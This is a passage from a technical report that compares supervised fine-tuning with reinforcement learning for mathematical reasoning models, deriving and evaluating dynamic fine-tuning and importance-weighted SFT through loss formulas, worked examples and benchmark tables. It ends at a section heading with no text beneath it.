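# Dynamic fine-tuning and importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning for reasoning models

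## What does plain supervised fine-tuning optimise, and why look for an alternative?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows pretraining, in which a language model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of mathematics from a vast body of text. In SFT, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of prompts and good answers, so that its own answers become more like the examples. Reasoning models write out their working before they give a result, so their examples are worked solutions from people or from a stronger model.

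The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that score well. In 2025 several research groups reported that models did better on unfamiliar tasks after RL than after SFT. Two attempts to repair SFT with ideas from RL followed in mid-2025. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which rescales the loss on each word or word fragment. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) introduced importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which rescales the loss on each example.

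### Training on demonstrations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. SFT goes through a demonstrated answer position by position. At each position the model receives the prompt and the demonstrated tokens up to that point, and the training program looks up the probability p of the token that actually comes next in the demonstration. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), summed over the T tokens of the answer:

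L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so this sum equals the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero only if the model is certain to reproduce the demonstration word for word. It does not measure whether the final result is correct.

Take a demonstration that begins "Whence x =", and a model that finds the first word very unlikely.

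| Demonstrated token | Probability p | Loss, −log p | Gradient at the token's logit, p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whence | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

The total loss is 5.40, and "Whence" accounts for 85% of it. The last column shows the gradient with respect to the logit, which is the model's raw score for a token before scores are converted into probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so all three logits rise, and the logit of "Whence" rises most. Every competing token has a gradient equal to its own probability, so its logit falls. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) derives this pattern for a family of losses, and for NLL the gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p. Plain SFT weights every token's log-probability equally, but the unlikely tokens supply most of the training signal.

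The gradient can also be written with respect to p, and this form matters for the rest of the report. The slope of −log p is −1/p, which is −100 for "Whence" and about −1.1 for "=". The two versions agree because a small change in a logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. For "Whence", 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 gives 0.99 again.

The unlikely token in this example only affects style, so ignoring it does the model no harm. But it could just as easily have been the one step of the solution that the model had not learned.

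### Training on rewards

RL treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. A reward r scores each answer. In mathematics it is usually 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward J, the average of r over answers y that the policy π itself produces for prompts x. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four, its expected reward on that problem is 0.25. The slope of J with respect to the model's parameters is the policy gradient:

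∇J = average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x), over answers y drawn from π

The SFT gradient contains the same term, ∇log π. In SFT the answers come from a fixed file and each counts in full, whereas in RL they come from the current model and are weighted by their reward. Most of the comparisons below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training also pushes down the probability of wrong answers, whereas plain SFT has no term that does this.

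RL theory also includes a way to evaluate one policy using another policy's answers. Suppose a reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and only B is right, so A earns a reward of 0 and B earns 1. The current policy gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, so its expected reward is 0.6, but a plain average over the reference model's answers gives 0.2. To correct this, we multiply each answer's reward by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The weight is 0.5 for A and 3 for B, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6, the current policy's expected reward.

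Qin and Springenberg write the expected reward in this form. It holds only if the reference model could have produced every answer the current policy can produce, and large weights make estimates from it erratic. If the reference model had given B once in a thousand answers, B's weight would be 600, and most samples of a hundred answers would contain no B.

Developers have good reasons to prefer SFT to RL. Wu and colleagues point out that SFT is the only option when a dataset contains only good answers, with no wrong answers for contrast and no way to score new ones. RL needs a reward, careful tuning and a lot of computation, since the model has to generate new answers throughout training. RL can also fail to start if every sampled answer is wrong, because every reward is then zero and so is the gradient.

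### The origin of "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two tasks whose rules they could alter. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four card values using arithmetic. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images. The researchers first used SFT to produce a common starting model, then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal computation for each.

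| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text (% solved) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images (% solved) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text (% of steps correct) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images (% of steps correct) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The pattern was the same when the cards' appearance changed. After training on black cards only, the success rate on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

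The collapse under SFT is far more striking than the gain under RL, which was three or four points in the card game. RL's gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Under the changed rule of the text game, RL added 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one. Chu and colleagues found that every RL run in the text game failed without initial SFT, because the untuned model did not keep to the required format. They also found that RL could not restore the performance of a model after too much SFT.

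### Three meanings of "generalise", and the tests for them

Later work uses "generalisation" for at least three abilities: solving new problems of the same kind and difficulty as the training examples, solving harder problems of that kind, and improving, or at least not getting worse, in other domains, such as programming after training on mathematics. A method that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

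Most of the evidence on DFT and its relatives comes from a handful of tests:

- MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from a large collection of school competition mathematics.
- Minerva Math consists of undergraduate science and mathematics questions from MIT course material.
- OlympiadBench contains problems at the level of national and international olympiads.
- AIME 2024 is that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US olympiad with 30 problems, so that one problem is worth 3.3 points.
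- AMC 2023 is a set of 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the easier round before the AIME.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.

For a model trained on ordinary maths solutions, MATH500 mostly measures the first ability, AIME and OlympiadBench put more weight on the second, and GPQA Diamond measures the third. Wu and colleagues report average@16, the mean accuracy over 16 sampled answers to each problem. Averaging removes much of the random variation from sampling, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the 0.41% that one of their untuned models scored there means two right answers out of 480.

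### Does the belief hold?

When the demonstrations are good, SFT does only slightly worse than RL on new problems of the kind the model was trained on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same maths problems. SFT used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, while RL used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. MATH500 accuracy rose from 60.4% to 85.0% with SFT and to 87.8% with RL. On AIME 2024 the two methods differed by 3.7 points, or about one problem. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on smaller models. RL beat SFT on MATH500 by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

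The changed rules of the card game are harder to classify, and a repeat of that experiment shows why. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban positions but none in which the prompt had renamed the four moves. It still had the skill, because it scored 93% when the prompt gave the new names but the researchers still accepted the old ones. All the training prompts had used the same names, so training did not require the model to use that part of the instructions. With randomly chosen names in training, success on the renamed versions rose to between 84% and 92%.

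Lin and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that varied prompts resolve the failure that Chu's group reported. The original test counts the jack, queen and king as 11, 12 and 13, which changes the instruction and also introduces numbers that never occur in training. On this test, training with varied prompts and answers without reasoning gave 7% for the Qwen model and 6% for a Llama model. Both models scored 86% when the demonstrations included worked reasoning and 89% when the prompts were also varied, compared with 80% and 76% for RL.

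Training on worked reasoning did the same for harder problems. When the card game included values from 14 to 19, the Qwen model's success rate was 2% after SFT on bare answers, 84% after SFT on reasoning with varied prompts, and 69% after RL. RL was still clearly better in one case, five-card games with the Llama model, where it scored 37% to SFT's 23%. However, the experiment favoured SFT in two ways. The demonstrations came from a model already trained with RL on the same task, and some of the RL runs were poor. After RL, for example, the Llama model solved only 43% of even the ordinary Sokoban positions.

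The case against SFT looks strongest in other domains. After maths-only training, Huan's SFT model fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on a programming test, while the RL model rose to 40.6%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the SFT model fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the RL model rose to 70.0%. Shi and colleagues tested two base models on five general question sets each, and found that SFT lowered nine of the ten scores while RL raised nine. In more specialised work, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) finds RL consistently ahead in legal translation, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) finds that RL, unlike SFT, avoids copying frequent combinations from the training data.

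Some of these losses may not reflect lost knowledge. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its SFT models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test on which guessing among the listed options would earn about 10%. A score that far below chance probably means that the model no longer gives its answers in a form the scoring program can recognise, which is still a fault.

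Three lines of work attribute the gap more to the training data and schedule than to the loss. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, confirmed that RL preserves more of a model's earlier ability than SFT does at equal accuracy on the new task. They then ran SFT on answers from an RL-trained model and got the same trade-off as with RL. Drift, the distance between the tuned model's output probabilities and the original's, predicted forgetting.

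Hou and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects SFT. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B produced eight answers per problem, while the usual SFT set has one. With one answer per problem, SFT matched RL in mathematics but did worse elsewhere. With as many correct answers as RL had seen, about 39,000, SFT nearly matched RL. With all 138,000 answers, including wrong ones, it matched RL. It outperformed RL when trained on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. These results concern SFT as a training method and are of limited use to anyone hoping to avoid RL, since most of the data came from an RL run.

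The third explanation is that many experiments stop too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long maths solutions from Qwen3-32B, the same pairing of models as in Huan's study. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. Over eight passes, most scores outside mathematics dipped and then recovered. By the end, GPQA Diamond had risen from 44.1% before training to 63.3%, and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. However, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing or got worse, and the larger models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests, though the two runs used different amounts of computation.

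Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) survey both camps in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and suggest that poor generalisation may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT. The newer experiments support this for large models trained on long, verified solutions, but much real data is very different.

Ren and colleagues also trained on NuminaMath, a public collection of human-written solutions that are often short and sometimes skip steps. Qwen3-14B-Base fell from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH500 and from 37.5% to 20.4% on a programming test. Training instead on concise solutions to the same problems by Qwen3-32B raised both scores, to 82.4% and 40.3%. Wu and colleagues used a version of NuminaMath for their main experiments, so they compared DFT with plain SFT on data where plain SFT does badly. Those poor results are also a reason to look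 at the loss, because a developer who has only such solutions, and no stronger model to rewrite them, can still change how much each token counts.

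## What does dynamic fine-tuning change in the loss?

DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives that token. Plain SFT adds up −log p over the demonstration, and DFT adds up a weighted version:

L = −(sg[p₁] log p₁ + sg[p₂] log p₂ + … + sg[p_T] log p_T)

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which means p is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The data and the model stay the same, and the change takes one line of code. A token at p = 0.9 keeps nine-tenths of its loss, while "Whence", the token at p = 0.01 in the example above, keeps a hundredth.

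Wu and colleagues posted the method in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They reach this loss by rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. The algebra is short and sound until the last step, which replaces the derived loss with a different one.

### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

Take a prompt x with one demonstrated answer y*. The SFT gradient for this pair is −∇log π(y* | x). It can also be written as a sum over every possible answer, with a factor that removes all the terms except one:

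−∇log π(y* | x) = −Σ 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y | x), summed over all answers y

The factor 1[y = y*] equals 1 when y matches the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the model:

SFT gradient = −average of w · r · ∇log π(y | x), over answers y drawn from π

with r = 1[y = y*] and w = 1/π(y | x)

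The minus sign appears because SFT minimizes a loss while RL maximizes a reward. Otherwise, this is a policy gradient in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, and that reward is weighted by 1/π. This importance weight is the probability of y* in the data, which is 1, divided by its probability under the current model.

In the example, the model gives "Whence x =" a probability of 0.01 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.0045. Sampling from the model would produce these three tokens about once in 222 attempts, and that sample would have a weight of 222. On average, the weight cancels out the rarity, as it must if the rewriting is exact.

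Wu and colleagues see the weight as the fault in SFT. It grows as the demonstration becomes less likely, so in their account training makes very large updates on the rare occasions when a sampled answer exactly matches the demonstration, which destabilises training and leads to overfitting. But plain SFT takes its answers from a file and samples nothing, so its actual updates have no such spikes. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that the NLL gradient on any logit is always smaller than 1 in size, however unlikely the token. Wu and colleagues' criticism still holds in that unlikely tokens supply a disproportionate share of the training signal.

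### Cancelling the weight

The remedy is to multiply the gradient by 1/w, which is π(y* | x), with a stop-gradient to hold it constant. The weight disappears, and what remains is an ordinary policy gradient with a reward of 1 for copying the demonstration. The corresponding loss for a whole answer is:

L = −sg[π(y* | x)] · log π(y* | x)

The slope of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so the π in front cancels the π underneath:

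∇L = −sg[π] · ∇π / π = −∇π

A DFT step therefore follows the gradient of the probability, whereas an SFT step follows the gradient of its logarithm. This is consistent with the RL interpretation, because if a reward is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else, its expected value is the probability of producing the copy.

Wu and colleagues compare this uniform reward with RL from verifiable rewards, in which every correct answer gets a reward of 1. The similarity is limited because a checking program accepts any route to the right result, whereas DFT gives no reward to a correct solution worded differently from the training example.

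### The effect on each token

The same cancellation applies to a single token, so the gradient of the token-level loss is −∇p. The derivative of p with respect to the correct token's logit is p(1 − p), so gradient descent pushes that logit up in proportion to p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p under NLL.

| Demonstrated token | Probability p | Pull under NLL, 1 − p | Pull under DFT, p(1 − p) | Where DFT aims p, 2p − p² |
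|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whence | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.02 |
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

"Whence" accounts for 62% of the total pull on the three correct logits under NLL but only 3% under DFT, where "x" accounts for 71%. The DFT pull is strongest at p = 0.5 and fades towards both ends. Near p = 1, the two losses hardly differ because both pulls are close to zero. Almost all of the difference comes from tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

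DFT also scales the downward push on competing tokens by p, so at any one position it changes the size of the update but not its direction. The direction of a whole training step does change, because the step sums updates from many thousands of positions, each scaled by its own p.

DFT is unlikely to be just SFT with a lower learning rate, even though its gradients are all smaller than the NLL ones. Wu's group trained with the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor makes little difference. They also tried four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0002, and DFT outperformed SFT at all of them.

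The last column of the table comes from *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), which expresses each loss as the distribution it pulls the model towards. For NLL, the demonstrated token's target probability is always 1. For DFT, it is 2p − p², and the other tokens share the remainder in proportion to their current probabilities. A demonstrated token with a probability of 0.01 has a DFT target of about 0.02, which is almost no change. The DFT target approaches the NLL target only when the model is already nearly certain of the demonstrated token.

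These targets describe a single demonstrated token, but across a dataset similar contexts may continue in different ways, and the two losses then have different minima. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "hence". NLL is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 60% and 40%. The average of 1 − p is lowest when the model always writes "so", because moving probability from "hence" to "so" adds more matches with the demonstrations than it removes.

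Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, derive this result by treating DFT as a series of rounds. If training reaches the optimum in each round, each token's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by its frequency in the data. A model that starts at 50–50 between "so" and "hence" moves to 60–40 after one round, 69–31 after two and 98–2 after ten. In the limit, the most common token gets all the probability, provided the model gave it some to begin with.

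Real training takes small steps and stops long before any such limit, but Hu and colleagues observed the same tendency. In the example they plot, DFT soon put nearly all the probability on the top-ranked token, while SFT kept it more spread out. Always writing "so" does no harm to a proof, but this concentration makes the probabilities of a model trained with DFT a poor guide to how often each continuation occurs in the data.

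### Why the stop-gradient matters

Without the stop-gradient, the loss on a token would be −p log p, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token, and training could lower the loss by making that token less likely. The loss is zero at p = 1, but it also falls to zero as p approaches 0. It peaks at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, where its slope, −log p − 1, changes from positive to negative. Gradient descent would therefore raise p when it is above 0.37 and lower it when it is below.

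Without the stop-gradient, the slope for "Whence" would be 4.61 − 1 = 3.61. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives a downward push of 0.036 on the logit, whereas DFT gives an upward push of 0.0099. Training would therefore make demonstrated tokens that were already unlikely even less likely. With the stop-gradient, the push on a demonstrated token's own logit is never downward, although p can still fall because of updates at other positions.

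The value of the DFT loss is a poor measure of progress. As a token's probability p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.35, then falls to 0.09 as p reaches 0.9. A developer who wants a number that falls steadily can minimise 1 − p instead, which has the same gradient and needs no stop-gradient. Li and colleagues use this form in their experiments and describe DFT as essentially equivalent to it.

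### From whole answers to single tokens

The RL derivation ends with a loss on whole answers, which Wu and colleagues replace with the token-level loss for a numerical reason. An answer's probability shrinks rapidly with length. If every token in a 300-token solution had a probability of 0.8, the solution would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. A 200-token solution with the same token probabilities would get nearly five billion times as much weight, so a few short answers would dominate each batch.

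The DFT paper cites proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, as a precedent for applying importance weights token by token. The parallel is loose, because the PPO weight is the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under a slightly older copy, so it usually stays near 1. The DFT weight is the token's raw probability, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

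The replacement also changes which tokens count. The gradient of the whole answer's probability is:

∇π(y* | x) = π(y* | x) · (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log p_T)

The whole-answer loss gives every token in an answer the same weight, as in plain SFT. In the example that weight is 0.0045 for all three tokens, so "Whence" still supplies 62% of the pull. This loss gives less weight to unlikely answers, but not to unlikely tokens within an answer. DFT is known for down-weighting unlikely tokens, and only the token-level step introduces this.

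Wu's group also tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the T-th root of the answer's probability. It does not shrink toward zero as the answer gets longer, and in the example it is 0.165, again the same for all three tokens. They compared the versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained heavily on mathematics. The scores are average@16 accuracy in per cent, and the last column averages MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

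| Weight on the loss | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.66 | 15.88 | 19.38 | 15.92 |
| None (plain SFT) | 43.76 | 12.63 | 18.75 | 18.01 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 31.26 | 16.47 | 19.84 | 15.75 |
| Geometric mean over the answer | 42.87 | 13.03 | 16.56 | 17.21 |
| Probability of each token (DFT) | 64.89 | 27.08 | 38.13 | 31.58 |

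Weighting by the whole answer's probability barely changed the model's scores, as expected when most answers have a weight close to zero. Weighting by the geometric mean gave scores within 2.2 points of plain SFT on every test, which is also expected, since both weight every token in an answer equally. Only the token-level version produced a large gain.

The ablation used one small model, and Wu's group found the whole-answer weights hard to tune, so a better set-up might have made them work better. Still, the result is a problem for the derivation, because the model learned almost nothing from the whole-answer loss that the RL argument yields, and the token-level loss that worked doesn't follow from that argument. Any explanation of DFT's gains has to start from what happens to individual tokens.

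Importance weights in RL involve the same trade-off. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), full-sequence weights are unbiased but have high variance, while token-level weights have lower variance but are biased. The geometric mean, which Wu's group took from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), reduces the variance but is still biased. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues for a single weight per answer because the reward also applies to the whole answer, and it describes token-level weights in GRPO as problematic. Its setting differs from supervised fine-tuning, though, because the model generates the answers itself and the weight corrects for small changes in the policy since then.

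The token-level loss also has an RL interpretation, but for a narrower problem. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) redoes the derivation one token at a time, with a reward for matching the demonstrated token and a weight of 1/p that DFT cancels. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) implements the same idea by having the model sample several candidates for the next token at each position in the demonstration. If only matches count, the weight on the demonstrated token is the share of samples that match it, which estimates p. With many samples, the loss approaches the DFT loss.

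In this reading, each position is a separate one-step task, and the model returns to the demonstrated text after every guess. DFT then maximises the expected number of correct guesses, which in the example is 0.01 + 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.41 out of three.

This sum does not account for how each step depends on the ones before it. Raising the probability of "Whence" from 0.01 to 0.02 would double the model's chance of producing the whole demonstration, while raising "=" from 0.90 to 0.91 would improve that chance by about 1%. Both changes add 0.01 to the sum, so they count equally under DFT. When the rest of the solution needs the step that the unlikely token represents, the token-level loss cannot reflect that token's importance. As in plain SFT, the training contexts also come entirely from the demonstrations, so the model is not trained to continue from its own mistakes.

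A formal link between the two levels does exist. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, prove an inequality that, for a single demonstration, reduces to:

1 − π(y* | x) ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_T)

DFT lowers the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the probability that the model fails to reproduce the demonstration. The bound is 1.59 for the example and 60 for the 300-token solution, and neither value is informative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound becomes useful only once the model can reproduce the whole answer with fewer than one expected error, and models are far from that on long reasoning solutions.

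### Where the loss comes from

Both NLL and the DFT loss belong to a family that Li and colleagues use to compare objectives for fine-tuning:

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

The loss (1 − p^α)/α equals 1 − p at α = 1. It approaches −log p as α approaches 0, because p^α is then close to 1 + α log p. The gradient on the correct logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p), so α controls how quickly it shrinks for unlikely tokens. For "Whence", with p = 0.01, the magnitude is 0.99 under NLL, 0.099 at α = 0.5 and 0.0099 at α = 1. Larger values of α give more weight to tokens that the model already finds likely, and at α = 10 the gradient is largest at p = 0.91. Li's group call losses such as 1 − p prior-leaning, because the model then learns mostly from tokens it already finds fairly likely. They call NLL prior-averse.

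This family of losses is older than language-model fine-tuning. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed it in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* for image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled pictures. They compared the gradients −∇p/p and −∇p, which also appear in the DFT derivation, and they also identified 1/p as an implicit weight on difficult examples. Their argument, which doesn't involve RL, is that this weight helps when labels are clean but causes overfitting when they are wrong.

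The case for 1 − p rests on its symmetry, meaning that the loss summed over all c possible labels is always c − 1, whatever the model predicts. If some labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other classes, they only rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the best classifier remains the best as long as the share of wrong labels is below (c − 1)/c. The NLL sum has no fixed value, and one confident prediction that contradicts a wrong label can make it very large. The theorem does not transfer directly to worked solutions, where the flaws are skipped steps and odd phrasing rather than random tokens, but it does show why a loss that gives unlikely labels little weight in training can be sensible.

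Zhang and Sabuncu also found that a loss equivalent to 1 − p can make learning much slower. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a network trained from scratch with this loss never got above 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while the same network trained with NLL reached 39.92% after seven. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, which makes the gradient about a hundredth of the NLL gradient, so learning barely starts. They settled on values of α between 0 and 1 as a compromise.

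Pretrained language models start with much better predictions than untrained networks, at least in mathematics. In the four models that Li and colleagues measured, the tokens of the maths training solutions had a mean probability of between 0.76 and 0.81 before fine-tuning. This makes 1 − p a realistic choice, which it once was not, but it also suggests that the old problem will return wherever a pretrained model predicts the training tokens as poorly as an untrained network would.

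Focal loss, from computer vision, has the opposite emphasis to dynamic fine-tuning. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ, usually with γ = 2, to reduce the influence of easy examples. An object detector examines a huge number of image regions, most of which are plainly background, and together these easy cases can swamp the rare objects. By the formula in Li's appendix, focal loss with γ = 2 would pull "Whence" with a strength of 1.06, slightly more than NLL, and "=" with only 0.003. Wu and colleagues note the contrast and argue that the main difficulty used to be underfitting, but for large language models is now overfitting and memorisation.

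In text generation, the DFT update dates back to GOLD, a method that Pang and He (2020) introduced in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. GOLD treats demonstrations as data for offline RL, meaning RL on a fixed set of answers. Pang and He too began with importance weights for whole sequences, found them sensitive to training settings and slow to converge, and switched to token-level weights. They acknowledged that the resulting estimate is biased and explained that it optimises the model's own choice of token in contexts taken from the demonstrations. The denominator of the weight is the unknown probability that the human writers would produce the text. Pang and He assumed that this probability was the same for every demonstration, so it drops out as a constant.

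In the simplest version of GOLD, every demonstrated answer earns a reward of 1, and each token's gradient is p · ∇log p, which is also the DFT gradient. Wu and colleagues distinguish their method from GOLD because GOLD relies on the unknown distribution and the equal-probability assumption. The two methods therefore justify the same update differently.

GOLD's early results were modest. On a question-writing task, the simplest version raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, from 14.23 to 14.96. On news summaries it made almost no difference. Versions with a more refined reward, based on the probability that a conventionally trained model assigned to the human text, reached a BLEU score of up to 16.10 on the question task. For the simplest version, perplexity on unseen question data, which is the exponential of the average NLL per token, rose from 29 to 111. The model had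 become much worse by the standard of plain SFT while writing slightly better questions, as one would expect from a loss that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

Ji and colleagues arrived at the same token loss in 2023 by trying to minimise total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions and is less sensitive to outliers than NLL. Their loss multiplies −log p by p / (γ + (1 − γ)p), again with a stop-gradient on the weight. It equals plain SFT at γ = 0 and DFT at γ = 1. With γ = 0.1, "Whence" would have a weight of 0.09, nine times its weight under DFT.

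Both predecessors also set a minimum weight so that unlikely tokens would still contribute to training. Pang and He tried minimums of up to 0.2, started from a model that had already had ordinary training, and computed the weights from a copy of the model that they updated only periodically. Ji and colleagues added their minimum to compensate for a model's near-random predictions early in training. DFT has no minimum and computes its weights from the current model at every step, so a token that starts with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual loss until training on other tokens makes it more likely.

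## What does importance-weighted fine-tuning change, and how does it differ?

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) multiplies the loss on each demonstration by a ratio: the answer's probability under a recent copy of the model, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. Qin and Springenberg posted the method in July 2025, a month before DFT appeared. With q for the recent copy and π_ref for the reference model, the loss on an answer y to a prompt x is:

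L = −w · log π(y | x), with w = q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

All tokens in an answer share the same weight, and no gradient flows through that weight. In the language-model experiments, q and π_ref both began as copies of the starting model, so every ratio between them was initially 1, which in principle makes the first steps plain SFT. An answer then gains weight if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. DFT, by contrast, differs most from SFT at the first step, when the model assigns low probability to many of the demonstrated tokens.

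### Filtered data as a reward

Developers often collect more answers than they use and keep only the good ones. Suppose a reference policy wrote the whole pool. Qin and Springenberg treat the selection as a yes-or-no reward, with r = 1 for an answer that passes the filter and r = 0 for one that fails. The expected reward J of the model in training then has the importance-weighted form from the first section:

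J = average of r · π / π_ref, over answers drawn from π_ref

To get from here to SFT, they use the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x. The two sides are equal only at x = 1. Putting π / π_ref in place of x gives:

J ≥ average of r · (1 + log π − log π_ref), over answers drawn from π_ref

Discarded answers have r = 0, so they contribute nothing. For the rest, the terms 1 and log π_ref don't depend on the model being trained, so they only add a constant. That leaves the average log-probability of the kept answers, multiplied by the share of answers that pass the filter. Plain SFT maximises the same average, so it raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

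In the first section's example, the reference model gave answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and only B was right. Before training, the model matches the reference, so the ratio is 1 and both J and the bound are 0.2. Once the model gives B 60% of the time, J is 0.6 but the bound is only 0.2 × (1 + log 3) = 0.42. If the model always gives B, J is 1 and the bound is 0.52. Because J and the bound are equal at the start, any rise in the bound guarantees a reward above the starting value. But the further the model moves from the reference, the looser the bound becomes.

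*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches the same objective by starting with RL on a fixed set of answers and removing the wrong ones. Removing them prevents the collapse that can occur when training lowers their log-probabilities without limit. It also keeps the model close to whatever produced the data, which limits progress until someone samples new answers.

### A movable bound

The SFT bound is exact only where the model equals the reference, and the reference never moves. Qin and Springenberg therefore introduce a second distribution q, which they are free to choose, and apply the inequality to π / q instead:

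J ≥ average of r · (q / π_ref) · (1 + log π − log q), over answers drawn from π_ref

Only log π depends on the model being trained, and its coefficient is now q / π_ref, the iw-SFT weight. In the example, if q is the model that gives B 60% of the time, the bound for that model is exactly 0.6. If training then raises the probability of B to 80%, J is 0.80, the new bound is 0.77 and the SFT bound is 0.48.

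Where π equals q, the bound matches J in both value and slope. A step of iw-SFT with a fresh copy and no limits on the weight therefore follows the policy gradient for the filter's reward, which is a much stronger property than being a lower bound. The inequality holds for any positive q, even one whose values do not add up to 1, so any set of positive weights on the kept answers gives some lower bound on J. Limiting the weights still gives a lower bound, but a looser one.

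### Older versions of the idea

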